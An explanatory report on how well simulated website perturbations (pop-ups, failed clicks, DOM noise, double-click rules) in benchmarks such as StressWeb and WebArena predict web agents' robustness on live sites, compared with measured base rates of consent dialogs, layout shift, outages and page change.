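# How well simulated web changes predict the reliability of web agents on live websites

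## Web agents and how their robustness is tested

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task by reading web pages and issuing browser actions such as clicking and typing. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and a large language model, usually one that can also process images, determines the steps. Developers use web agents to fill in forms, compare prices across shops and test web applications. Most of the websites these agents use were designed for people, and the sites change without notice. Pop-ups cover buttons, content loads late, and owners redesign pages. An agent's robustness is its ability to keep completing tasks under these conditions.

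Researchers often test robustness on simulated websites, which are built or copied for testing and run under the tester's control. The tester makes a deliberate change (a perturbation) to the site or its network connection, keeps the task the same, and counts how often the agent still succeeds. Testers have no such control over live websites, which are public sites that their owners run for ordinary users. How well results on a simulated site predict results on a live one depends on how agents and pages interact.

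### The agent's loop

Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers who build browser agents on Google's models, describes a loop of four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a certain point. The program carries out the action in a browser, then sends the model a new screenshot. This repeats until the task is complete or something stops the run.

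The model controls the browser through a browser driver, a software library that opens pages, clicks and types on command. Playwright and Selenium are two common ones. The set of possible actions is small. OpenAI's computer tool has nine, including click, double-click, type, scroll and wait.

Agents differ more in what they receive as input. The simplest input is a screenshot. Another is the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code, which is complete but often very long. Agents are also often given the accessibility tree, a simplified text description of the page's elements made for screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a subset of the DOM that keeps each element's role (a link, for example), text and properties. *WebArena* also numbers the elements, so an agent can ask for a click on element 1582 when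 the tree lists 1582 as "Add to Cart". *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines images and text by drawing numbered boxes around the clickable parts of a screenshot and supplying the text of those parts.

Whether an agent reads the screenshot or the accessibility tree matters for robustness, because some page changes affect only one of them. Tilting a button by twenty degrees changes only the screenshot, while adding invisible, irrelevant elements to the page's code changes only the accessibility tree.

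WebArena and WebVoyager both assume that an agent observes the page afresh before every action, but newer agents don't always do this. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs to operate the browser, and one such program can contain several actions, loops and conditions. More can then happen between observations, which is presumably why OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to check the screen after a short group of actions.

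### One task, three versions of a shop

Suppose an agent is told to add the cheapest laptop to the basket on a stable shopping site. It can do this by typing "laptop" into the search box, sorting the results by price, and clicking "Add to basket" beside the first one. But He and colleagues found that an agent asked for the cheapest product might skip the sorting and settle for a cheap one already in view. This is an ordinary failure of competence, which can occur without any perturbation.

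Asynchronous loading, in which content arrives or changes after the page first appears without a full reload, can make an agent choose the wrong product. Suppose the shop first shows yesterday's prices from a stored copy while it fetches today's in the background. Laptop A is listed at £349, above laptop B at £399. Three seconds later, A's price changes to £429, but the rows stay in the same order. Google's sample code waits up to five seconds for the browser's load event after each action, then one more second before taking a screenshot. The load event fires before the new prices arrive, so the screenshot shows A at £349. The agent adds A to the basket and reports success. Its clicks all landed correctly, but A is the wrong laptop because B is now cheaper.

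The driver offers little protection. According to *Navigations*, a page of Playwright's own documentation, modern pages go on fetching data after the load event and "There is no way to tell that the page is loaded". Before the driver clicks an element that a program has named, it checks that the name matches exactly one element and that this element is visible, motionless, uncovered and enabled, according to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*. A button beside an outdated price passes all of these checks. Google's sample code would skip them anyway, because it clicks at a pixel position and *Auto-waiting* lists no checks for that kind of click. OpenAI's sample driver does look again just before it clicks, because the page may have changed, but it verifies only the target's position.

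Slow pages can also cause the opposite problem, where a button appears before the page's scripts have made it respond to clicks. Playwright's documentation warns that a click at that moment has no effect. The agent can handle both problems by checking the page again before it acts or by waiting, and Google's models can request a five-second pause for this purpose.

In the third version, the owner has redesigned the shop. The laptops and prices are the same, but the sort menu is now behind a small icon, and "Add to basket" leads to a page that offers a warranty before it confirms anything. An agent that reads the accessibility tree may still find the sort menu if the designers gave the icon a text label. But every agent has to get past the warranty page, and one that stops after clicking "Add to basket" leaves the basket empty. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) simulates changes of this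 sort with websites that exist in several versions, which differ in look, code and workflow but keep the same tasks and data.

### What a perturbation changes

A partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information, describes all three cases compactly. Ishmam and Marino model a website this way, and Zhou and colleagues use much the same formalism. Four parts of the model matter here.

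The state, *s*, is everything true of the site at a given moment, including the contents of the basket, the records in the database and any requests still under way. The agent has no direct access to it. It receives an observation, *O*(*s*), which is the screenshot or tree that the state gives rise to. When the agent takes an action *a*, the transition function produces the next state, *T*(*s*, *a*). At the end a reward function, *R*, gives 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. (Zhou and colleagues let the reward depend on intermediate states as well.)

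A perturbation replaces *O* with another function *O′*, or *T* with *T′*, or both, and keeps the goal the same. Decoy elements in the page's code change only *O*, because the correct click still has the same effect. If a link now needs a double click and nothing on the page indicates this, only *T* has changed. The warranty page changes both, and so does a pop-up, since the agent sees a new box and its clicks no longer reach the button underneath.

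Whether a change affects only a page's appearance or also what an action does depends on how the agent names its target. If a button moves to the other side of the page, an agent that uses the command "click element 1582" still clicks the button, but an agent that clicks at the button's old coordinates now hits empty space.

Delayed price changes fit the scheme worst. In both papers *T* is deterministic, or nearly so, and the state changes only when the agent acts. A price that changes by itself after three seconds requires a clock in the state. The same sequence of actions can then succeed or fail depending on the time between them, so the model's speed affects the result.

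A perturbation can also affect *R*. Some of WebArena's automatic checks find the outcome through the page's structure, for instance by reading the text of an element with a particular class name. If a perturbation renamed that class, the check would fail even if the agent had done everything right, and the tester would wrongly record a loss of robustness.

### Simulated and live test beds

WebArena is the standard simulated test bed. Zhou and colleagues avoided live websites because CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out), unpredictable edits and configuration changes would prevent fair comparisons of systems over time. They instead built four working sites: a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and an administration system for an online store. They also included a map, a copy of Wikipedia and a few small tools. The sites use the kind of open-source software that real sites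 use, filled with data sampled from real sites. Everything runs in Docker containers, self-contained packages that a tester can host on a private machine, and scripts reset the sites to the same starting state. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and programs judge most of the practical ones by their effect, such as whether an order now exists. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, against 78.24% for people. Those figures are now out of date, and Ishmam and Marino describe agents as closing the gap with humans on benchmarks.

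WebVoyager (He et al.) tests its agent on live websites. Its 643 tasks cover 15 sites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights, and the agent's browser is driven with Selenium. It uses live sites because they have the floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates that a hosted copy lacks and that an agent must handle in real use. It excludes sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, so it covers only the more accessible part of the web. Only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer stable enough to write down in advance. The rest are open-ended, have too many correct answers to list, or ask for changing information such as today's fare. A person or a model has to judge the runs, which introduces judging errors, and tasks can expire when a site changes. Testers also cannot restore a live site to an earlier state.

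Testers therefore have to trade realism against control. In a simulation, they can change one thing between runs of the same task, and if the score falls over enough runs, that change explains the fall. On a live website, the stock, advertisements or layout may also change between runs. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *StressWeb*, a benchmark of generated websites with built-in perturbations, that this uncontrolled variability makes it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it misread the page, planned badly or had unlucky timing.

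Others object that controlled sites leave out difficulties that agents meet on the live web. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) name three assumptions that limit what benchmarks can show about the open web: the infrastructure never fails, nobody tampers with the pages, and the sites don't change. A test can still combine some control with realism, though. Kara and colleagues insert faults into the traffic between the agent and an unmodified server, a method that also works on live websites. The tester then controls the fault, but the website itself can still change.

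### Scores and validity

Interpreting the result of any such test requires both the clean baseline and the retention. The clean baseline is the agent's score on the same tasks without a perturbation. Retention is the score under the perturbation divided by the clean baseline. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks on the clean site and 48 with pop-ups has a retention of 80%.

The ratio can make weak agents look good. An agent that drops from 30 tasks to 27 retains 90%, which looks better, but it still fails nearly three tasks in four. Retention is also noisier than either score alone. With 100 tasks, each of the two scores in the first example has a standard error of about five percentage points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the ratio is about ten points. On a test of that size, a gap of a few points between two agents' retention figures is very weak evidence of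 a real difference.

Even if its results are accurate, a test may lack construct validity, which means it does not measure the quality it claims to measure. Closing pop-ups takes extra steps, and testers cap the number of steps an agent can take, at 15 in tests by He and colleagues and 100 in tests by Bai and colleagues. Under a tight cap, an agent that closes every pop-up correctly may still run out of steps. Its lower score then reflects the cap as much as any confusion about pop-ups.

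External validity is whether a result found under test conditions holds under other conditions, here on live websites. A test can have construct validity without external validity. For example, the slow-price shop might measure very well whether an agent rechecks a price before acting on it. But if live shops seldom show outdated prices, or grey them out until the new ones arrive, an agent that scored poorly in the test would seldom fail this way on live sites. A good score could also mislead if live pages go wrong in ways the simulation leaves out.

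In their statement of limitations, Bai and colleagues call their perturbations "controlled abstractions designed to approximate realistic web variability" and add that real web environments may behave in more complex and dynamic ways than the benchmark captures. It is still unclear how good the approximation is, and whether an agent that can handle these perturbations will also be reliable on live websites.

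## How live websites vary, and how often

Bai and colleagues' StressWeb benchmark makes clicks and text entries fail at random with a probability of 0.35. How harsh this test is depends on the base rate, or how often such failures happen on live websites. Researchers have measured some base rates quite well, usually for reasons unrelated to agents. For example, privacy researchers count consent dialogs, and search engine companies study how quickly pages change.

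Comparing these measurements with a perturbation requires care because most of them count sites or pages, whereas a perturbation usually affects a single action or page load. If 5% of sites are down at any moment, an agent that works on one site for an hour will probably meet no failures, but it may instead find that every page load fails. The figures also describe visits by ordinary people or by crawlers, which are programs that automatically open many pages and record what they find. An agent clicks through whole tasks like a person, but it may run on a rented server like a crawler.

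### Loading times, scripts and layout shift

HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) draws on tests of 16.2 million websites and mostly uses data from July 2025. It found that 98.1% of pages request at least one JavaScript file, a script that runs in the visitor's browser. Almost every page could therefore change after it first appears, though many scripts only record the visit.

Much of this code comes from outside companies. HTTP Archive's *Third Parties*, a chapter of the same survey, lists functions they supply, such as advertising, payment processing and content delivery. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) compared 420 popular .com sites as they appeared from ten countries. Depending on the country, between 66% and 82% of the sites contacted at least one advertising, analytics or social media tracker. Each of these requests goes to a server that the site's owner doesn't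 run and that can be slow even when the site itself is working well.

HTTP Archive's *Performance* reports loading times using laboratory tests and records from Chrome users. The main content of a page (its largest visible image or block of text) appeared within 2.5 seconds on 74% of desktop pages and 62% of mobile pages. It took more than four seconds on 7% of desktop pages and 13% of mobile pages. These figures reflect what most visitors to a page experience, so some visits to fast pages are still slow. Even so, the ten-second delay that Kara and colleagues add in their tests is long for desktop browsing.

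A page can also be visible but too busy running scripts to respond. In laboratory tests, the median page was busy for a total of 92 milliseconds on desktop and 1,916 milliseconds on mobile, and the slowest tenth of mobile pages were busy for over 7.5 seconds. A busy page usually responds to a click late rather than losing it, and HTTP Archive doesn't report how often a click arrives before the button works at all.

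HTTP Archive's loading figures also cover little of what happens after the first page of a visit. Many modern sites use asynchronous loading to move between pages, and HTTP Archive notes that current measurements do not always fully capture these changes. They could easily miss a late price correction like the one in the laptop shop. There is some evidence that later pages are harder to use. On mobile, 69% of them respond quickly, compared with 80% of home pages, and HTTP Archive suggests filters, carousels and form validation as reasons. On desktop the difference is small, at 95% compared with 97%.

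Layout shift, the unexpected movement of elements on a page, has a better measure. The score for a single shift is

impact fraction × distance fraction,

where the impact fraction is the share of the visible screen that the movement affects, and the distance fraction is how far the elements move, divided by the length of the screen's longer side. Google treats a total of up to 0.1 as good and anything above 0.25 as poor. In July 2025, 72% of desktop pages and 81% of mobile pages had good scores, and about one page in ten had a poor one.

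Buttons can move even on a page with a good score. Suppose a strip 86 pixels high appears at the top of a window 1,280 pixels wide and 700 high, and pushes everything else down. The movement affects the whole screen, so the score is 1 × 86/1,280, or about 0.07, which is good. But a button 40 pixels high has moved by more than twice its height, and an agent that clicks at its old coordinates will miss it. On a phone screen 700 pixels high, the same shift would score 0.12, which is not good. So the share of desktop pages where a badly timed click could miss is probably higher than the 28% that lack a good score. An agent that waits for the page to settle will avoid many of these misses, since late-loading images and fonts cause much of the movement.

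Images cause shifts when a page's code doesn't give their size. The browser first lays out the page as if the image had no height, then moves everything below it when the image arrives. On desktop, 65% of pages have at least one image like this. These images have a median height of about 100 pixels, and one in ten is taller than about 413 pixels.

### Changes to content

The large studies of how often pages change are old. *A large-scale study of the evolution of web pages* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2003) describes a crawl that downloaded about 151 million pages once a week for 11 weeks. Large pages changed more often and more severely than small ones, and the amount of change varied widely between top-level domains such as .com. The paper also cites an earlier crawl by Cho and Garcia-Molina, who downloaded 720,000 pages every day for four months. Of these pages, 40% changed within a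 week, and 23% of the .com pages changed daily. That crawl detected changes by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, so a new date at the foot of a page counted as much as a new price.

Weekly changes matter mostly between test runs rather than during them. If all pages changed at random moments and at the same rate, with a 40% chance of changing in a week, each would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing during a ten-minute task. The true average must be higher, because some pages change many times a day and account for a large part of all changes. In *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, a study for Google, Grimes and O’Brien tested whether a large set of rapidly changing pages changed at random moments, and found significant differences in how the pages behaved. An agent that compares air fares probably uses pages that change rapidly.

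The amount of change a study measures depends heavily on which pages it samples. Adar, Teevan and colleagues (2009), in *The Web Changes Everything*, objected that earlier work on long-term change had used random pages that perhaps nobody visited. They selected 55,000 pages to represent different patterns of user visits, which is closer to what an agent encounters.

Links disappear faster than pages do. Princeton University's *Characteristics of change for Web pages*, a set of course notes, summarises a study by Ntoulas and colleagues in which a quarter of links were new each week. After 12 months, 24% of the initial links remained, compared with 40% of the pages. At these rates, a route through a site that an agent has stored, or that a benchmark uses as the correct answer, would soon be out of date.

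None of these numbers are current. The crawls compared the code that a server sent, but today a page's code can stay the same while its scripts fetch different products or prices. Mobile pages have also become 202% heavier in the last decade alone, according to HTTP Archive. The old rates could be too low for what a visitor now sees, and we can't tell from them by how much.

### Consent dialogs and experiments

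Consent dialogs, or cookie banners, ask visitors for permission to track them. Their prevalence has been measured better than that of any other kind of pop-up. In August and September 2024, Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues visited up to 10,000 popular sites on national domains, such as .de and .fr, in each of 31 European countries (*A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, 2025). They found a dialog on 67% of the 254,148 sites they recorded. They checked 100 sites per country by hand and found that their detector was wrong on about 2% of them.

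Dialogs are much less common outside Europe. Yu and colleagues found them on 73.8% of their 420 sites when visiting from Germany and 72.9% from Spain, but on only 36.7% to 46.2% from the eight other countries. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to 743 popular sites from eight places and found dialogs on 60–61% of the sites from the three EU locations and on fewer from the others.

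Older studies report lower numbers. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) reports cookie banners on about 47% of the 10,000 most popular sites when visited from EU countries, and on under 30% when visited from elsewhere. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2021) reports an average of 40.2%, but its detector missed 17 of the 65 banners in a sample of Dutch sites, so the true rate was probably higher. The studies used different lists of sites and different detectors, so the increase over time may be smaller than it looks.

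Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the visitor's location matters. Nouwens and colleagues conclude from earlier research that sites adapt their dialogs more to the country where they are based than to where the visitor is. But Yu and colleagues compared only .com sites, and they cite research that found .com sites to be the exception to this rule. Both can be right, because a shop with a .de address probably shows its dialog to everyone, while a .com shop may first check where the visitor is.

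An agent in Europe will therefore meet a consent dialog on most sites, so a test that treats the dialog as a disturbance reverses the usual situation there. However, these dialogs are often less obstructive than a test's pop-ups. The median banner in the 2021 study was 86 pixels high on a 700-pixel screen, with 31 words and two links or buttons. An agent could usually ignore a banner of that size and carry on with its task. Rejecting tracking is harder, because many dialogs have no reject option on their first screen. This was the main reason Nouwens and colleagues judged only 15% of sites to be minimally compliant with the law.

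A/B experiments are much harder to count. In these, a site's owner randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a page, for instance with the basket button in different places. A crawler that visits once receives only one version, with nothing to compare it to. None of the surveys above gives a rate for experiments. To estimate one, a researcher would have to load each site in many separate browser profiles at the same time, then rule out personalisation and advertising as causes of any differences.

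### Failures

In the crawl by Nouwens and colleagues, 4.66% of 270,369 sites were unreachable and another 1.34% blocked the crawler. The unreachable share ranged from 2% of Estonian sites to 11% of Italian ones. The crawler gave up on a site after two minutes, so the unreachable sites include both those that had a brief problem and those that no longer existed. An ordinary agent would probably be blocked more often, because the crawler used software that disguises automated browsing and opened no more than four sites at a time.

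A stricter criterion gives a much higher number. Prasad and colleagues visited 1,005 sites ten times in each of 64 combinations of location, browser and response to the consent dialog. They kept a site only if at least five of the ten visits succeeded in every combination. 26% of the sites failed, often because of CAPTCHAs or because they blocked visitors from certain countries. This means that about a quarter of popular sites are unreliable for at least some kinds of visitor, not that a quarter of visits fail.

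The 6% of sites that failed is far below the 35% of actions that fail in StressWeb, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because these surveys didn't count failed clicks on working sites. Bai and colleagues call their setting moderate stress. Exaggerating the failure rate is reasonable, since a fault that occurs once in a hundred actions would rarely appear in a test with 149 tasks. But the resulting score can't be read as the success rate to expect on live sites.

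Pages can also fail because of script errors, which new releases of a site can introduce. Kara and colleagues defend their choice of network, server and script faults by citing studies of web failures from 2005 to 2011. This is a reasonable argument for testing such faults, but it doesn't establish how often a tester should inject them today.

### What a single rate hides

Even an accurate, recent estimate of how often a variation occurs leaves out how long it lasts, whether it tends to occur with other variations, whether it depends on who is visiting, and whether it is a reaction to the visitor's behaviour. All four affect how an agent should respond.

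Persistence is how long a condition lasts. If a server is down for an hour, an immediate retry will also fail. In the decision process described earlier, the outage is part of the state *s* and survives a page refresh. Kara and colleagues expect a good agent to refresh the page after an injected error, which is sensible for a brief fault but won't bring back a deleted page.

Data from Yu and colleagues suggest that failures cluster on particular sites. They visited 525 global sites from each of ten countries, and about 95% of visits succeeded. The roughly 250 failed visits fell on just 105 sites, so 80% of the sites loaded in all ten countries. If every visit had failed independently with the same probability, only about 60% would have done so (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A failure on a site therefore makes a failure from another country more likely, though failures may not persist over time.

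Faults are also correlated. A page's main content loads in several steps, starting with the wait for the server's initial response, so a slow server delays everything that follows, including the scripts that make the buttons work. The agent may find a missing image, an unresponsive button and a late layout shift on the same page, all with the same cause. A test that introduces one fault at a time never produces this combination.

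Similarities between websites can make them easier for agents to use. Nouwens and colleagues found that specialist companies supply 67% of consent dialogs, and that three organisations hold 37% of the market. An agent that learns a few common designs can handle the dialogs on thousands of sites. But if one supplier changes its design, the agent could start failing the same day on every site that uses that supplier.

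Some variation depends on the visitor's location and browser. Of the 420 sites that Yu and colleagues compared, 119 showed a consent dialog in all ten countries and 97 showed none anywhere. On the other 204, nearly half, the dialog appeared only in some countries. The average rate is therefore not the chance of seeing a dialog on a given visit. On the same site, an agent in Madrid may see one every time it arrives with a fresh browser, while an agent in Toronto may never see one. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, Brave contacted 31% fewer advertising and tracking domains than Chrome when both ran in Ohio.

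What a site shows also depends on past visits. Prasad and colleagues began each visit with no stored data, but a person who has already answered a dialog usually doesn't see it again for some time. An agent that uses its owner's everyday browser will therefore probably see fewer dialogs than these surveys recorded. It may also be logged in, which can change the prices, menus and security checks on a page. Its owner's account may be in an experiment group that other visitors aren't in.

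Finally, websites react to what the visitor does. Nouwens and colleagues waited ten seconds on every page and simulated mouse movements, because they had noticed that some sites show their consent dialog only after a delay or after the visitor does something. An agent that takes its screenshot early may plan a click that the dialog then blocks. The visitor's answer to the dialog also affects how many trackers load. When Prasad and colleagues visited sites from France and accepted all cookies, the average number of advertising and tracking domains that a site contacted rose from 9.3 to 33.9. In Ohio, where most trackers load without permission, it rose only from 48.5 to 56.2.

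An agent's attempts to recover from an error can cause more trouble. A server may return error 429, "Too Many Requests", when a visitor sends requests too quickly. If the agent responds by refreshing the page several times, it prolongs the problem. Many sites also watch for signs of automation, such as rapid repeated requests.

### The same failure rate, with and without bursts

Suppose the laptop shop fails to answer 5% of requests on average, and the agent's task takes 20 requests spread over five minutes. Each request could have a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. Or the shop could answer every request except during one 72-minute outage a day, which is also 5% of the time. The table gives the agent's chance of finishing the task if it starts at a random moment and makes no mistakes of its own.

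| What the agent does after a failed request | Independent failures | One 72-minute outage a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 36% | 95% |
| Retries immediately, up to twice | 99.8% | 95% |
| Retries every minute for up to 75 minutes | Almost 100% | 100% |

If each request independently has a 5% chance of failing, an agent that gives up after one failed request completes a 20-request task only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Two immediate retries nearly eliminate the problem, because all three attempts fail only once in 8,000 requests. During an outage, the same retries barely help, because all three attempts fall within a few seconds of each other. But the outage affects only the 5.3% of tasks that overlap with it, so even the agent that gives up finishes 95% of the time.

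If the real shop failed in bursts, a test with independent failures would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the first two agents. It would also fail to distinguish the second agent from the third, the only one that copes with the outage. A tester who ran every task on the live site within a single hour would miss the outage completely about 91% of the time. Otherwise, the tester would see a cluster of failures that made the shop look much less reliable than it is.

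StressWeb's random failures seem to be independent of one another. People needed an average of 7.0 steps per task on the clean sites and 10.3 when actions could fail, and they still completed every task. If failures were independent at a rate of 0.35 and people repeated each failed action until it worked, they would need 7.0/0.65, or about 10.8 steps. This perturbation therefore tests whether an agent notices that nothing happened and tries again, but not whether it knows when to wait or stop.

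The measured rates and the properties that matter most for each kind of variation are as follows.

| Kind of variation | Measured rate | Source and date | Main properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow main content | Over 4 seconds on 7% of desktop and 13% of mobile pages | HTTP Archive, July 2025 | Delays scripts and images together; depends on device and connection |
| Layout shift | No good score for 28% of desktop and 19% of mobile pages | HTTP Archive, July 2025 | Often follows late images or fonts; depends on screen size |
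| Requests to trackers | At least one on 66–82% of 420 popular .com sites | Yu and colleagues, published 2026 | Depends on location and browser; increases after consent |
| Content change | 40% of 720,000 pages within a week | Cho and Garcia-Molina, cited by Fetterly and colleagues in 2003 | Lasts until the next edit; some pages change far more often than others |
| Loss of links | 76% gone after 12 months | Ntoulas and colleagues, cited by Princeton University | Usually permanent, so retries don't help |
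| Consent dialogs | 67% of 254,148 European sites | Nouwens and colleagues, August–September 2024 | Depend on location and earlier answers; may appear only after a delay or mouse movement |
| Unreachable sites | 4.66% of 270,369 sites | Nouwens and colleagues, August–September 2024 | May be brief or permanent |
| Blocked visits | 1.34% of 270,369 sites | Nouwens and colleagues, August–September 2024 | Depend on the visitor's browser and location; react to behaviour |
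| Script errors | No rate in these surveys | None | May last until the owner fixes them; one error can disable several functions |
| A/B experiments | No rate in these surveys | None | Depend on the visitor's group; usually stay the same between visits |

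## Perturbations written into the page

The most direct way to perturb a simulated website is to change its code. A tester can put a pop-up over a button or make a click do nothing while the rest of the site stays the same. StressWeb does this in six ways, including making clicks and text entries fail at random. Bai and colleagues found that all six lowered agents' scores, but the average loss ranged from 8% of the clean baseline to more than half of it. The perturbations also differ in how closely they resemble what happens on live websites, and the most damaging one is probably among the rarest there.

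### How StressWeb works

Testers usually write tasks for an existing website, but Bai and colleagues wrote 149 tasks first and broke each one down into the pages, actions and data changes it requires. An automated system then generated ten working websites to support these sequences, and people checked the sites and corrected small faults. The sites are an online shop, a food delivery service, a restaurant booking service, a notebook, a calendar, an email program, a list manager, a professional network, a ride-hailing service and a cloud file store.

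This method gives every task a working route to completion, so a broken link can't be mistaken for an agent's error. It probably also makes the sites tidier than live ones, because the generator built the pages and functions that the tasks needed. A live shop may have thousands of pages that are irrelevant to a given task.

Each model attempted the 149 tasks in seven settings, one clean and six perturbed, for 1,043 evaluations per model. The score is the share of checkpoints passed. A checkpoint is an intermediate goal, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, and a script checks the DOM after every action to see whether the agent has reached it. An agent that finds the right restaurant and fills in the booking form but never submits it might pass two of three checkpoints without making the booking, so the share of tasks completed could be well below the scores reported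 here.

At each step, the agent receives the page's HTML, the current and two previous screenshots, and a record of its past actions and their results. It normally identifies its target with a selector, a short expression that matches an element in the HTML, such as a button containing the word "Submit". If selectors keep failing, it can click at coordinates instead. A run ends when the agent declares that it has finished or failed, or after 100 steps.

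Two of the perturbations change what the agent observes. Visual distortion resizes text and tilts or moves elements. DOM noise adds hidden and decoy elements to the code, splits up text, and alters or encodes some of the content. Two others disrupt the agent's actions. One can make clicks and text entries fail at random, and the other can interrupt the task with pop-ups whose messages and controls vary. The remaining two make certain elements respond only to a double-click. One includes a notice on the page explaining this, while the other has no notice and a single click only selects the element.

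### The scores

The table gives the percentage of checkpoints passed by four of the eight models, the average for all eight, and the average number of steps people took per task.

| Setting | o4-mini | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of eight models | Retention of the average | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.4 | 55.0 | 55.5 | 43.0 | 53.9 | – | 7.0 |
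| DOM noise | 57.9 | 51.5 | 49.6 | 40.9 | 49.8 | 92% | 7.0 |
| Random failures | 54.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 39.7 | 46.1 | 86% | 10.3 |
| Visual distortion | 54.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 | 38.5 | 45.8 | 85% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 50.3 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 80% | 9.7 |
| Double-click, with notice | 38.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 31.3 | 58% | 7.8 |
| Double-click, no notice | 33.7 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 24.1 | 26.2 | 49% | 7.7 |

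The computer science graduate students who provided the human baseline passed every checkpoint in every setting. So the perturbed tasks were still possible, and the scripts could still detect a correct result after a perturbation changed the page's code.

Bai and colleagues write that clean scores range from 46.7% to 61.4%, but their table lists 43.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They write that performance under perturbation falls to between 34.6% and 50.1%. For seven of the eight models, these figures are averages that include the clean score. Without it, the range is 33.3% to 48.2%.

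Every model scored lower in every perturbed setting than in the clean one. With 149 tasks per setting, chance could explain a drop of a few points for a single model, but not drops in all 48 comparisons. Rankings by retention are less informative. When double-clicks were required without notice, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best retention of all eight models (56%) and GPT-5.2 had the worst (42%), but their scores under this perturbation were less than a point apart. Haiku's retention was higher because its clean score was lower.

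The clean scores are surprisingly low. People needed seven steps per task, whereas the agents took an average of 62 and still missed almost half the checkpoints. In 58.4% of clean runs, the agent at some point performed exactly the same action twice in a row. The agents were evidently struggling even without perturbations, perhaps because of the tasks or the way they had to specify their clicks. This limits what the comparison can show, because if an agent never reaches the checkout page on the clean site, we can't learn how it would handle a pop-up there.

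All eight models also date from 2025, so these numbers shouldn't be taken as a measure of the agents that people use today.

### Distorted pages and cluttered code

Visual distortion combines common changes, such as text that gets larger when a user zooms in and elements that move when an image loads late, with rare ones, such as tilted buttons. These agents also normally used selectors, so they were largely safe from the missed clicks that layout shifts can cause on live sites. The 15% loss under visual distortion therefore isn't an estimate of the loss layout shift would cause, and it could be too low for an agent that clicks at coordinates.

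DOM noise is easier to defend. Bai and colleagues based it on redundant code and on the obfuscation that some sites use against crawlers. No survey described above gives a rate for such obfuscation, but live pages often have long and untidy code for other reasons too. The agents kept 92% of their clean score, which is the most reassuring result in the study. However, every agent in this comparison also received a screenshot, so the result applies only to agents that do.

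### Failed clicks and pop-ups

Clicks do sometimes fail on live websites, for instance when a button appears before its script is ready. StressWeb's version is unrealistic mainly in its frequency. If each action fails independently with probability 0.35, the chance of at least one failure in a task of seven actions is

1 − 0.65⁷ ≈ 95%.

If the rate were 2%, chosen only for illustration, the chance would be 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. An agent that repeated each failed action until it worked, as the students seem to have done, would average 3.8 failures per task at the higher rate and 0.14 at 2%.

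How often actions fail in the simulation affects which differences between agents the test can detect. Consider two agents that make no mistakes of their own, one of which abandons the task if a single retry fails, while the other keeps retrying. At a failure rate of 35%, an action fails twice in a row about 12% of the time, so the first agent completes only 40% of seven-action tasks and the second completes them all. At a failure rate of 2%, the first agent completes 99.7%, so the 60-point difference in the simulation would shrink to 0.3 points, too small for users to notice.

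The models kept 86% of their clean score on average under this perturbation, although an agent that never retried would complete only 5% of seven-action tasks. The models must often have noticed that nothing had happened and tried again. On live sites, retrying would help only with brief faults.

StressWeb's pop-ups are probably also more frequent than those on most live sites. People took 2.7 more steps per task with pop-ups than without. If one click closes each pop-up, a seven-step task contained nearly three pop-ups. A closer imitation of live European sites would show one consent dialog on the first page of most tasks and no pop-ups after that.

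The agents needed about 11 extra steps to deal with the interruptions, four times as many as people did. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 85.8 steps per run in this setting, so some of its runs must have reached the limit of 100. Part of the 20% average loss may therefore come from agents that were coping with the interruptions, but too slowly to finish within the limit.

### Double-clicks and adaptation

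On most of the web, a single click activates links and buttons. The exceptions are mostly applications that imitate desktop software, such as Google Drive, where one click selects a file and a double-click opens it. This convention would seem normal in StressWeb's file store but very strange on its food delivery site. No survey has measured how often live sites require a double-click, but the rate across the whole web must be low. So although the double-click perturbation halved the agents' scores, it would account for few failures on live sites.

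It could still reveal how agents behave when an action doesn't have its usual effect. People needed less than one extra step per task after the change. If the same students worked through many tasks, they had to discover the rule only once, while an agent starts each run with no memory of the others. But the agents also failed to learn within a run. When agents were given no notice of the change, 96.0% of runs contained an exact repeat of the previous action, and there were three times as many repeats in total as on the clean sites. In the longest loop, an agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Bai and colleagues describe such long loops as rare on the clean sites, although the longest one there was 54 actions.

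Repeating an action is the correct response when clicks fail at random. In that setting, 83.2% of runs contained a repeat, and the longest series of repeats was only 28. The agents also repeated actions in the double-click setting, where this couldn't work, even though the page now showed the clicked element as selected, which meant the click had registered.

The notice helped some models much more than others, though it should have removed the need to work anything out. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained about 10 points, while GLM-4.6V gained only 0.3. Even with the notice, the average score was 31.3%, far below the clean average of 53.9%.

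The software that carried out the models' commands may explain some of these failures. A browser recognises a double-click only if the two clicks follow each other quickly, and two separate click commands would normally be too slow because the model thinks between them. The agent therefore needs a special double-click command. Bai and colleagues abbreviate the list of commands in their published prompt, so it isn't clear that the agents had one. Two models did much better with the notice, which suggests that they had some way of double-clicking, but a better-documented command might have produced higher scores.

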